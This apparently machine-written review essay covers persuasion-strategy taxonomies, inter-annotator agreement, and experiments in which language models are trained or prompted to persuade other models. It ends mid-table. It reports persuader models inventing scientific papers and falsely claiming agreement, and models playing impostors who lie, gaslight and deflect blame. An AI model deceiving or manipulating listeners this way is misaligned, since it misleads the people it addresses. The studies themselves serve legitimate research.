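### Can a category be manipulative in itself?

Wei and colleagues list 42 strategies and classify 11 of them as "misaligned", or bad in themselves, because they either distort the facts, as false promises do, or coerce the listener, as threats do. The researchers classify the other 31 as "aligned", or acceptable. These include complimenting, framing, time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which they describe as the subtle and often unconscious activation of certain thoughts.

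Ordinary people might sort the strategies differently. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 techniques. Participants imagined someone trying to talk them into an action that would benefit the speaker, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from an employer. They placed each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and also rated how harmful it was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

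Presenting logical reasons had the lowest average, 1.9, and threats had the highest, 6.6. A statistical analysis of the ratings then produced two groups, one for persuasion and one for manipulation and coercion combined. Of the 40 techniques, 18 fell mostly into the persuasion group and 12 mostly into the other, while 10 were too evenly split to place. Techniques that would share one of Han and colleagues' categories were often not grouped together.

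| Category | Mostly persuasion | Evenly split | Mostly manipulation or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Logical reasons, evidence | Making a claim | |
| Authority | The speaker's own credentials | | Referring to a superior |
| Emotional | Humor, stories, empathy | Emotional pleas | Guilt, anger, threats |
| Social | | Social norms, group opinions | Peer pressure |

These results don't support calling all authority or emotional appeals manipulative. They also conflict with parts of Wei and colleagues' list. Wei and colleagues classify guilt as acceptable, but 130 of the 160 ratings of guilt in the Bath Spa study fell into the manipulation and coercion group.

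People also disagreed about single techniques. Even giving logical reasons was placed in the group for manipulation and coercion in 57 of 159 ratings. The scenario may partly explain this, since someone who gives you excellent reasons to steal from your employer may well seem manipulative because of what he wants you to do, not how he argues. The study is therefore a doubtful guide to debates about bus fares, where the persuader wants agreement with a claim and may gain nothing from it.

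Many philosophers define manipulation as covert influence, so Muir and colleagues expected the most manipulative techniques to be the most covert. Participants instead rated friendliness and humor as the best at hiding a speaker's intentions, and threats as the worst. Muir and colleagues conclude that people can fail to guard against techniques that look harmless. They may be right, but the participants already knew that the speaker wanted something from them, so they were guessing how well a technique would hide a motive from somebody who didn't know.

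The opposing view is that manipulation depends on how a persuader uses a technique, including whether what she says is true and relevant to the claim, and whether the listener knows who is trying to persuade him and why. Muir and colleagues partly agree, since they removed the context on purpose and acknowledge that power and existing relationships can change how people see a technique. Wei and colleagues build part of this view into their list. They define social proof as pointing to what most people do, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial", so a persuader who lies about what most people do isn't using the acceptable strategy.

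Suppose Nadia is campaigning for free buses and tells a councillor who voted for the last fare rise, "Missed hospital appointments went up by a fifth after that." She wants him to feel guilty. If the figure is true, the fares are a likely cause and he knows about her campaign, then he has good reason to feel guilty and she hasn't manipulated him. But a man who invents a survey and hides that he sells buses has manipulated his listener.

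Threats are the hardest case for this view, because a threat can be true and open. The man who mentions the casino may intend to tell the councillor's wife, and he is open about what he wants. But his threat has no bearing on whether buses should be free, so it fails the test of relevance. Peer pressure often fails this test too.

This seems better than sorting whole categories into good and bad, because it explains why people would judge two appeals to guilt, or two appeals to authority, differently. Gradual concession is the one doubtful case among the nine, because it can either start with a mild point, which requires no trick, or rely on an ambiguous one, which works only if the listener doesn't notice the change of meaning.

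An annotator could record truth, relevance and disclosure separately from the nine categories. She could usually judge relevance by reading the conversation. To judge truth, she would have to check the persuader's claims elsewhere, and to judge disclosure, she would have to find out what the listener knew about the persuader, including whether it was a machine.

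## How labels are assigned and how consistently

One annotator may label "Fares are a tax on being poor" as framing while another labels it as rhetoric. If annotators often disagree, the count of rhetoric in a model's arguments depends on who labels them. Researchers can check how often annotators disagree by having two people label the same texts and comparing the labels.

### From arguments to percentages

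Suppose a researcher has 2,000 turns from debates about bus fares and wants to know how often persuaders use each of the nine categories. She could proceed like this:

1. Choose the unit, which here is one speaker's turn.
2. Write rules for borderline cases. For example, naming the source of a figure is an authority appeal only if the persuader relies on the source's standing.
3. Allow several labels. For each turn, the annotator answers nine yes-or-no questions, and may answer no to all of them.
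4. Ask two people to label the same 200 turns without consulting each other.
5. Compute their agreement on each category. If it is low, they revise the rules and label a fresh sample.
6. Give the rules to a language model and compare its labels with the people's.
7. Let the model label the remaining turns, then report the percentage of turns that contain each category.

Step 5 uses a fresh sample because two people who have just argued about a turn will probably agree on it the second time, even if the new rule is no clearer. Step 6 also needs turns that nobody has used to adjust the model's instructions, because if a researcher tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

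How a researcher questions the model can also affect how accurately it labels strategies. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compares two methods on articles that people had already labelled for six strategies. In the simpler method, a model answered a short yes-or-no question about each strategy. In the other, the model received background on the strategy and wrote a paragraph analysing the article, and the researchers then derived a score. The second method was more accurate for all six strategies, but the researchers also chose the best cut-off score for each strategy, which may explain part of the improvement.

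The percentages from step 7 usually add up to more than 100, because a turn with three labels counts toward three categories. Chen and colleagues found only logos in 40.9 percent of their ChangeMyView replies, logos with pathos in 25.8 percent, logos with ethos in 15.4 percent and all three in 15.2 percent. Adding these gives about 97 percent for logos, 41 percent for pathos and 31 percent for ethos. The total is about 169 percent, or an average of about 1.7 labels per reply.

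When each category is reported as a percentage of turns, one can become more common without any other becoming rarer. If a researcher divides by the number of labels instead, the shares add up to 100%, so when a model starts citing more evidence, its share of emotional appeals falls even if it makes as many as before.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of consistency is the percentage of units on which two annotators agree, but it can be very high for a rare category. Suppose two people look for authority appeals in 100 arguments:

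| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| First annotator doesn't | 3 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 95 arguments (4 + 91). But an annotator who never used the label would still agree with the first one on 94. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two would have reached by chance:

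kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each used the label as often as they did, but on arguments picked at random. Both would mark 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.0042 of the arguments, and both would leave 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.8742 unmarked, for a total of 0.8784. With observed agreement of 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.8784) ÷ (1 − 0.8784), or about 0.59. For the annotator who never used the label, kappa would be 0.

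If a category instead appears in about half the arguments, both annotators might mark 48, the first alone 2, the second alone 3, and neither 47. They would still agree on 95 percent, but chance agreement would be only 0.5, so kappa would be (0.95 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.90. On a popular scale from 1977, the first result is "moderate" and the second "almost perfect", although the annotators disagreed about five arguments in both cases.

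The lower figure reflects real disagreement about authority appeals and isn't just a quirk of the formula. Of the nine arguments that at least one annotator marked as containing an authority appeal, both marked only four. The annotators' totals, 6 and 7 percent, are close enough to estimate how common authority appeals are. The labels are much less useful for testing whether arguments with authority appeals changed more minds, because each annotator's labels pick out a different set of arguments.

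Kappa for a rare category is also unstable. If the annotators had agreed on one of the three arguments that only the second annotator marked, kappa would have been 0.69 instead of 0.59. If neither annotator finds any cases, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two people looked for a strategy called negative fabrication and neither found any. The paper gives a score of 1.00 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, because the two agreed on every item, but this doesn't show that they would both recognize a negative fabrication if they saw one.

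### One number for a whole list

Researchers who use many categories often report a single average kappa. A macro average is the mean of the separate kappas for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A micro average is one kappa calculated from the yes-or-no decisions for all categories, pooled in a single table.

For the two invented categories above, the macro average is (0.59 + 0.90) ÷ 2, or about 0.74. The micro average is calculated from the two tables added together. Out of 200 decisions, both annotators say yes to 52, the first alone says yes to 4, the second alone to 6, and neither to 138. Observed agreement is still 95 percent, chance agreement is about 0.59, and kappa is about 0.88. The common category supplies most of the "yes" decisions, so the micro average hides much of the difficulty with the rare one.

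The gap can be just as large in real data. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how chatbots persuade people who have only asked for information or advice. They used a list of 40 techniques. On 53 chatbot replies, two expert annotators had a macro kappa of 0.597 and a micro kappa of 0.847. With so few replies, many of the techniques may have appeared only once or twice, and a single disagreement about one of those can reduce its kappa to zero. The micro kappa shows that the experts mostly agreed about the techniques that came up often.

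Both figures may overstate how consistently people can apply the categories. The experts first labelled the replies independently and then resolved their disagreements through discussion, and Poungpeth and colleagues present the kappas as the result of that discussion. Two other experts using the same definitions might agree less. The same process gave kappas of 0.906 and 0.912 on 65 comments by Reddit users. These may have been easier to label, since more than a third of the Reddit comments in the study contained no technique.

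When tested as annotators, GPT-5 mini found more techniques than the experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer. The researchers therefore asked for up to three prominent techniques per reply and counted a label as correct if either expert had given it. Gemini then did best, with an "accuracy@3" of 98.1 and a "precision@3" of 58.3. If these terms have their usual meanings, almost every reply got at least one correct label, but about four in ten labels were wrong. With this limit, a reply containing five techniques would have at least two left unlabelled, probably the less noticeable ones.

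### Where people agree and where they don't

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports rater agreement separately for each category, which is more useful than an average. In the experiment, a language model or a person argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about science, logic or probability. Two trained raters labelled 140 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 across 13 of the 14 categories, with a median of 0.62, and was 0.36 for the remaining category, misleading statements.

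Kappa was highest for whether the listener opened the conversation with a question, which hardly requires judgment. Several of the other labels resemble parts of the nine categories, including mathematical arguments (kappa 0.68), analogies (0.61) and appeals to authority (0.56). The raters agreed about appeals to authority in 95 percent of conversations, almost exactly as in the invented example. They agreed in 96 percent about concession, where the persuader gives up the claim, but its kappa was only 0.48.

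Raters agreed on which statements were false with a kappa of 0.76, more than twice the figure for misleading statements. A rater can look up a factual claim, such as the diameter of Jupiter, but to call a true statement misleading she has to decide what the persuader left out and what the listener would wrongly conclude. Agreement on the nine categories might vary for the same reason, since quoting a statistic is easier to recognize than presenting it in a favorable light.

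Jones and colleagues calculated these figures after narrowing their list of strategies. The raters started with 50. The researchers dropped three that neither rater had marked, kept those with adequate agreement and merged related ones, which left 14 categories built from 25 strategies. They used the same conversations to choose the strategies and to calculate the final figures, so some may have survived by luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the two raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and it then labelled all 3,563 conversations. But all the test conversations came from one experiment, in which an older model did the persuading, so nobody checked the labels on conversations with human persuaders or with the newer model, GPT-5.

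Merging similar strategies often raises agreement, because annotators no longer have to choose between them. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) compares the labels of three language models on 10,600 turns from conversations about giving to charity. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.38 to 0.54 on a list of 41 strategies, 0.44 to 0.62 on broader categories, and 0.66 to 0.75 when the only distinction was between turns meant to persuade and turns that just managed the conversation. On this evidence, a list of nine should be easier to apply consistently than one of 41, though its labels would be less specific.

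Agreement between models doesn't show that people would agree with them. Chen and colleagues asked eight language models to play the poster on ChangeMyView and judge whether each reply had changed their mind. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the real posters. The highest kappa between a model and the posters was 0.18. Labelling strategies is a different task, but models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes there too, and so agree on a label that people would reject.

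Some researchers ask people to check a model's labels rather than label from scratch. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, an expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), a study of how people and models argue in disputes, annotators first tried to assign the labels themselves, but agreed so poorly that the researchers had them mark GPT-4o's labels as correct or incorrect. Agreement was then at least 0.80 for every strategy, on a version of kappa adjusted for uneven categories.

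Checking a label is an easier test of agreement than choosing one, though. Shown "Fares are a tax on being poor" with the label "framing", two people might both accept it, even if one would have chosen "rhetoric" and the other no label at all. The 0.80 also measures how much the annotators agreed about which labels were correct, not how many were correct.

### Teaching a program to find techniques

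Another way to test a set of labels is to train a program on some of them and see whether it can predict the rest. Piskorski and colleagues did this with their collection of Slavic-language debates and social media posts, which contains 222 documents and 7,412 labelled passages, ranging from single words to several sentences. Two native speakers labelled each document using the list of 25 techniques and met to discuss unclear cases. A curator then corrected any labels that broke the guidelines.

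The annotators had the most trouble with techniques that required them to follow an argument over a longer stretch of text. They had to remember the original subject to recognize that it had changed, and what an opponent had said to recognize that it had been distorted. Preemptive rebuttal and gradual concession require the same kind of memory. Vague language was hard because the annotators had to notice that something was missing.

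The researchers measured their programs with a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the human labels that it finds). If people label 12 sentences as appeals to authority and the program labels 10, of which 6 are right, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. These are the results for some of the techniques, with the number of test sentences that contained each one in brackets:

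| Technique | F1 in Bulgarian | F1 in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.68 (38) | 0.27 (11) |
| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) |
| Appeal to fear | 0.40 (13) | 0.41 (32) |
| Appeal to values | 0 (8) | 0.61 (19) |
| Appeal to authority | 0 (6) | 0.61 (12) |
| Appeal to popularity | 0 (3) | 0.17 (8) |
| Repetition | 0.17 (16) | 0.21 (45) |

Across all 25 techniques, the macro average was 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, where the program had about half as many training sentences. These low scores don't prove that the human labels were inconsistent. The Bulgarian program was trained on only 35 sentences with an appeal to authority, and six test sentences are too few to judge reliably how well it learned.

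General-purpose language models given no training examples also did poorly. Piskorski and colleagues prompted five of them to identify which of the six broad strategies each sentence contained. When prompted for one strategy at a time, GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the annotator in the nine-category study, scored between 0.38 and 0.48 on manipulative wording. On justification, which includes appeals to authority, it scored 0.22 in Polish, 0.10 in Bulgarian and zero in Russian.

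### Labels from simulated debates

A researcher who needs more examples can have models write them. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, used only four strategies:

- causal: predicting or explaining good or bad consequences;
- empirical: giving evidence, such as statistics, examples or sources;
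- emotional: using language that expresses or arouses feelings;
- moral: appealing to right and wrong, justice or duty.

The list separates kinds of argument that Han and colleagues combine. In their scheme, causal and empirical arguments are both evidential appeals, and most moral arguments would be emotional appeals, because that category includes values.

Language models debated 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid one of four strategies. Another model checked each argument and could return it for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments averaging 63 words. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing an American of a particular age, sex, race, education and political leaning, then rated every argument from 1 to 5 on all four strategies. Ji and colleagues averaged the ratings and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict them.

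The researchers also recruited 355 college-educated people, who had to pass a quiz on the definitions before rating some of the arguments. The table compares RoBERTa's predictions with both sets of ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets put the arguments in the same order. The last column gives the kappa between people after the researchers reduced their ratings to yes or no.

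| Strategy | Correlation with GPT-4o's ratings | Correlation with people's average ratings | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Empirical | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Moral | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Emotional | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

RoBERTa learned to imitate GPT-4o's labels very well and people's labels moderately well. It might do less well on ordinary writing. The debaters were told to use or avoid a strategy, and a model sent back arguments that didn't comply, so clear cases were probably more common than usual. When the researchers tested RoBERTa on conversations about charity, passages that people had labelled "logical appeal" scored only 0.05 higher for causal argument than other passages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

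The disagreement between people is more troubling. On the original five-point scale, their average kappa was just 0.15, partly because "probably yes" and "definitely yes" counted as a disagreement. Ji and colleagues blame much of the problem on the scale. But kappa was still only 0.32 for yes-or-no answers, even with written definitions, a quiz and only four strategies.

A single GPT-4o rating had an average correlation of 0.51 with the consensus of human raters, compared with 0.33 for a single person's rating. If a researcher can use only one annotator, GPT-4o may be a better choice than a person recruited online. Copies of GPT-4o also agreed with each other more than people did, but this is weaker evidence in the model's favor, since copies of one model can be expected to make the same errors.

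### The labels in the nine-category study

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign the labels, but they report no human check of them. Human experts did read 100 conversations and judge how far the listener agreed with the claim, and their judgments matched the listener's own answers with a kappa of 0.725. This agreement supports the measurements of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can recognize a gradual concession.

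Errors in unchecked labels could make a difference between two models look smaller than it is. Suppose GPT-4o correctly labels 80 percent of the arguments that appeal to common ground, and wrongly applies the same label to 10 percent of those that don't. If an untrained model appeals to common ground in 20 percent of its arguments and a trained one in 40 percent, the labels will give rates of 24 percent and 38 percent, a difference of 14 points instead of 20.

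Labelling errors can also create a difference between models where none exists. Suppose that both models actually use common ground in 20 percent of their arguments, but the trained model's are politer, which leads GPT-4o to wrongly apply the label to 30 percent of those without common ground. The reported figures would then be 40 percent for the trained model and 24 percent for the other. To rule this out, people would have to label arguments from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

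GPT-4o's access to the persuader's hidden reasoning makes such an error more likely. The reasoning might include a plan to "find common ground with Bob" that the argument never carries out, and GPT-4o could label the plan anyway. The hidden reasoning also grew longer during training while the spoken arguments stayed about the same length, so GPT-4o probably read more planning from the trained model than from the untrained one.

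The trained model was given a list of the listener's likely objections and allowed to refute them, while the untrained model normally got no such list. The trained model's thoughts are therefore likely to mention objections, whether or not it answers them in its reply. This could raise the count of preemptive rebuttals in particular.

Longer thoughts alone can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o found some categories, including rhetoric and social appeals, less often after training. But a private plan is more likely to mention the listener's objections than to use a metaphor, and the categories that became more common included the three that a plan is most likely to reveal: common ground, gradual concession and preemptive rebuttal. Some of that increase may be real, and the hidden reasoning may even have helped GPT-4o recognize these strategies. Labelling the same arguments again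 without the thoughts would show how much of the increase was in the words listeners could hear.

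## Labelled debates between language models

Han and colleagues wrote their nine categories for a single experiment, in which a small language model practised arguing with another model until it got better at changing that model's answers. They concluded that the trained model had become more logical and more attentive to its opponent. The scores show that it became more persuasive, at least to some listeners, but it is harder to tell from the labels how, because the trained model also had information that the untrained one lacked.

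### Training a small persuader

In each conversation, a persuader called Alice and a listener called Bob take three turns each. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob is instructed to disagree with it at first. Han and colleagues trained two persuaders, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, both released in September 2024 and each with about 3 billion parameters. During training, Bob was always the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and the claims came from ChangeMyView. The researchers also tested the persuaders with other listeners and with claims from online debate sites and a collection by the AI company Anthropic.

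Before and after the conversation, Bob rates the claim from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), then rates the opposite claim on the same scale. A language model will sometimes agree with both, so Han and colleagues combine the two ratings into one agreement score:

S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(not Q)) ÷ 8

Suppose Q is "The city should make its buses free." At the start, Bob partly disagrees with it (1) and fully agrees with the opposite (4), so S is 0.5 + (1 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.125. After hearing Alice, he is neutral about free buses (2) and only partly agrees with the opposite (3), so S is 0.5 + (2 − 3) ÷ 8 = 0.375. The agreement shift is 0.25, or 25 points. If Bob agreed completely with both claims, he would score 0.5, the same as if he were neutral about both.

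The persuader, Alice, learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. After Alice wrote an argument and Bob replied, the training program compared his agreement before and after. It then made similar arguments more likely if his agreement had risen and less likely if it had fallen. The reward for a rise was the rise divided by the gap between his starting agreement and 1, so moving Bob from 0.125 to 0.375 earned 0.25 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.29. The same rise from 0.625 to 0.875 earned 0.25 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.67, on the assumption that someone who already mostly agrees is harder to move further. Smaller penalties discouraged Alice from repeating herself or writing more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

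The full method, ToMAP, also gives Alice three objections she predicted, along with a separate program's estimates of how strongly Bob agrees with each. These estimates, made on a five-point scale, were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing and 40 percent for GPT-4o.

### Who was persuaded

The table lists the average shift in agreement, in points, for the persuaders based on Qwen2.5-3B and for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Each listener's column averages results across the three sources of claims.

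| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (the training listener) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.76 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.60 |
| Full method | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.48 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.54 |

The small model trained with the full method beat GPT-4o by 39 percent overall, but the absolute difference is modest. One step on one of Bob's two ratings is worth 12.5 points, so GPT-4o moved the average listener by about one step and the trained model by about 1.4 steps.

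The model improved mostly against the listener it had trained with. Against Phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, the full method did barely better than no training, and reinforcement learning alone did worse. The gains of the persuader based on Llama 3.2 carried over much better to other listeners, with its score rising from 19.2 to 30.4 points against Phi-4 and from 7.9 to 18.9 against Llama 3.1. The Qwen persuader also improved against two listeners outside the main comparison, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. Training against one listener can therefore make a model more persuasive to others, but it doesn't always.

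In one example, the trained model argued to three listener models that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen's agreement rose by 37.5 points, Phi-4's didn't change, and Llama's fell by 25. Llama had answered with research from the Federal Reserve and the Economic Policy Institute, while the trained model kept returning to inflation and thin profit margins.

The full method's advantage grew when Han and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns each. By the end, the method was about 12 points ahead of the untrained model and 11 ahead of reinforcement learning alone, which had stopped improving after the first few turns. The model trained without the list of objections also repeated itself more, so the list may have helped simply by giving the persuader something new to talk about.

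### More logical, or better briefed?

GPT-4o labelled the arguments of the untrained and fully trained models. It found common ground appeals, preemptive rebuttal and gradual concession more often after training, and evidential appeals slightly more often. Rhetoric, social appeals and authority appeals became less common. Han and colleagues interpret the first group of changes as greater awareness of the opponent, and the rest as a preference for logic over sentiment. They don't mention emotional appeals or framing in their account of the changes.

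Some of this may simply be due to the prompt. Only the full method gives Alice the list of objections, with a warning in capital letters not to accept them. Any debater with such a list will probably use more preemptive rebuttals, whatever she has learned from practice.

Han and colleagues ran a comparison that could settle this, but they report only its effect on persuasion. Giving the untrained model the same list helped little and sometimes hurt, and taking the list away from the trained model usually made it less persuasive. Labelling both models' arguments, with and without the list, would show where the new mix of strategies came from. If the untrained model also used many preemptive rebuttals when given the list, the prompt would be enough to explain the mix. If the trained model still used them without the list, it would have learned something more general. Labelling the arguments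 of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone would also help, since it practised just as much but never saw any objections.

Another of their tests bears on whether the trained model was responding to Bob in particular. They kept the model the same but changed the estimates of how strongly Bob agreed with each objection. These are the average shifts with Qwen2.5-7B as the listener:

| What the persuader was told about Bob's attitudes | Agreement shift |
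|---|---|
| His actual answers | 19.1 |
| The program's estimates | 19.2 |
| That he fully agreed with every objection | 18.1 |
| Random attitudes | 17.8 |

The persuader lost only about 1.4 points out of 19 when it was given random information about Bob's attitudes, so it can't have relied heavily on knowing which objections Bob really believed. The objections were the same in every row and could have been useful for almost any opponent.

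Han and colleagues nevertheless call the attitude estimates crucial, because a model trained without them achieved a shift of only 11.9. The two results are hard to reconcile. The estimates may have helped the model learn even though it hardly needed them afterwards, or the training run without them may have gone badly for some other reason. Repeating each kind of training several times would help distinguish these explanations.

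Success at persuasion isn't good evidence of insight into the listener. In the experiments in *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, language models were more persuasive than people, even when success meant changing human listeners' real beliefs. The paper concludes that a persuader can succeed without explicitly working out what the listener thinks or wants, for instance through rhetorical strategies, and warns against crediting models with a humanlike ability to do this, known as theory of mind.

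The evidence that training made the model more logical is weaker still. Evidential appeals increased only slightly, and that category includes bad reasoning as well as good. Using fewer metaphors doesn't make an argument more valid. Some of the labels may also come from the private plans, which GPT-4o read but Bob never saw.

The prompt also affects the use of evidence. In early experiments, persuaders invented scientific papers and falsely claimed that Bob had agreed. Han and colleagues responded by adjusting the rewards and the prompt, which tells persuaders not to include unverified information. Both the trained and untrained models had this rule, so it can't explain the difference between them unless training changed how well they followed it. But the rule may have made both models cite research and experts less often, so the counts are a poor guide to what a persuader would do without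 it.

A more direct way to test whether persuasive models are logical is to judge the same debates for both persuasiveness and logic. Robinson and colleagues did this with 192 debates about British politics, involving 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Online workers compared 1,386 pairs of short excerpts, with seven people judging each pair. Their choices ranked all nine model versions above all 13 students. When the researchers ranked the debaters by who had won under the formal rules of their debating software, the models dropped substantially and the students were competitive.

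That shows a gap between sounding persuasive and winning. But debaters on this platform won when their opponents gave up, so a stubborn student could win without reasoning well. The workers also saw only four turns at a time, so they could have missed contradictions between the beginning and end of a debate. The gap still matters when interpreting Han and colleagues' results, because their training rewarded changes in the listener's answers whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

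### The same models as liars and investigators

If instructions can change the mix of strategies without training, a model should argue differently when it has a different role. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak and colleagues (2025) had language models play a text game modelled on *Among Us*, in which one player is secretly an impostor. The four other players, called crewmates, complete tasks around a map of 14 rooms while the impostor tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to throw out.

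Eight 2024 models from the Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families played 640 games, with each model taking both roles. Nobody suggested persuasion techniques to the players. Afterwards, Gemini Flash 1.5 tagged sentences in the discussions with techniques from a list of 25, including appeals to logic, emotion, rules and urgency, as well as lying, gaslighting and pretending not to know something.

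The tagger assigned 23,571 tags and found 22 of the 25 techniques, all except humor, sarcasm and self-deprecation. The most common were appeals to logic and shifting the burden of proof, which means demanding that others prove their innocence. On a sample of 11 games, the tagger's agreement with people was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than the counts for rare techniques.

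Crewmates appealed to logic and to their own credibility much more often than impostors did. Impostors often used distraction and deception, and accused others of what they had done themselves, which crewmates rarely did. The same eight models played both roles, so the difference came from their situation. Crewmates can report what they saw, but an impostor who did that would lose. This makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the list of objections changed the mix of strategies in Han and colleagues' experiment, though it doesn't prove it.

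Idziejczak and colleagues also found that players with more persuasion tags tended to win less often. The correlation was −0.24, so the number of tags accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in who won. A player whom everyone suspects has to defend himself, so being close to losing may have caused the extra persuasion. The correlation therefore doesn't show that persuasion backfired.

Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, either by saying what they were or by admitting to a faked task, but the crewmates pointed it out in only eight. In one game, an impostor called Dave began his message with "As Dave the impostor, I'll craft a response" before giving an alibi about making coffee. The others quoted this back at him, and he protested that it had only been "a meta-discussion", but they voted him out.

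### Five techniques on demand

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the persuader which technique to use, rather than labelling the techniques it chose. They selected 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests, such as one for a guide to giving presents to public officials, on which two models from different companies disagreed. The models then talked for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process three times.

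The five techniques roughly match some of the nine categories. Information corresponds to evidential appeals, norms to social appeals and empathy to emotional appeals. Elite cues, which mention admired people who share the persuader's view, resemble authority appeals. The instructions for the "values" technique suggest working out what the listener cares about and connecting the argument to it, so it falls between an emotional appeal and common ground. In a separate condition, the models could use any strategy in the debates.

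The table shows how often, in percent, each listener changed its stated position.

| Persuader's technique | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free debate | 54.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 44.4 |
| Information | 72.7 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| Values | 60.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| Norms | 62.9 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 41.1 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 38.3 |
| Elite cues | 64.4 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |

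No technique was best for every listener. Information worked best on GPT-5 and worst on DeepSeek, while GPT-OSS responded almost identically to all five techniques. Elite cues were the least effective technique on Claude and the most effective on DeepSeek. The listener mattered much more than the technique. GPT-5's results differed by at most 12 points across the five techniques, but when the technique was information, it changed position 45 points more often than Claude.

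Part of that gap may come from differences between the persuaders. GPT-5 and Claude seem to have argued with each other, so each faced a different persuader. Geng and colleagues also note that Claude often refused the borderline requests for safety reasons, which made it harder to persuade and may have helped it convince GPT-5 that a request was harmful. The comparison would be fairer if every listener faced the same persuader.

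Free debate is also an imperfect baseline for the techniques. In a free debate, both models defended their views, but when Geng and colleagues assigned a technique, they also told the persuader to change the other model's opinion. GPT-5's higher scores could therefore reflect the persuader's clearer goal. The results are grouped by assigned technique, which may differ from the techniques the persuader used. For example, a model told to use empathy can tell a sad story and still cite statistics.

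The ranking of techniques also depends on how the researchers measured a change of mind. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values shifted its rating most, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information. Appeals to values may have caused large shifts that did not always cross the midpoint, while information more often changed GPT-5's side when it was already close to switching.

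Geng and colleagues then tested what the models would do. In one dilemma, street artists want to hold a loud performance without all the necessary permits. A model might first say whether the city should allow it, then play an official who has to decide. GPT-5's decisions changed in 40 to 44 percent of cases whichever technique the persuader used, and technique had no reliable effect on behavior in a statistical test on GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated beliefs mostly changed early in the conversation, but their decisions kept changing throughout. Han and colleagues measured only stated agreement, so the shifts they reported may not predict what a listener would do.

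A persuader's mix of strategies might depend on its training partner, since listeners differ in which strategies persuade them. Han and colleagues' model learned from the reactions of Qwen2.5-7B and ended up using fewer social and authority appeals. If it had trained with DeepSeek, which was persuaded by elite cues more often than by information, it might have learned to cite prominent people.

### Can a model stand in for a human listener?

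Research on what persuades language models can be useful even if people respond differently. Han and colleagues point out that companies already use language models in customer service and that conferences use them in reviewing papers, so people may have practical reasons to persuade one. But a researcher who wants to know which strategies change people's minds needs evidence that models react in similar ways.

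Experts read 100 of Han and colleagues' conversations, and their ratings matched Bob's own with an accuracy of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.725. This is good evidence that Bob's ratings fit what Bob said in the conversations. It isn't evidence that the arguments would have changed the experts' own minds, because nobody asked them whether they were persuaded. They could recognise that Bob had given in to an argument and still think that Bob shouldn't have.

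Chen and colleagues had eight models play the posters on ChangeMyView. Across about 6,000 replies, the models agreed only slightly with the real posters, and the gap between them varied with the kind of appeal.

| Appeals in the reply | Changed the poster's mind | Changed the models' minds, on average |
|---|---|---|
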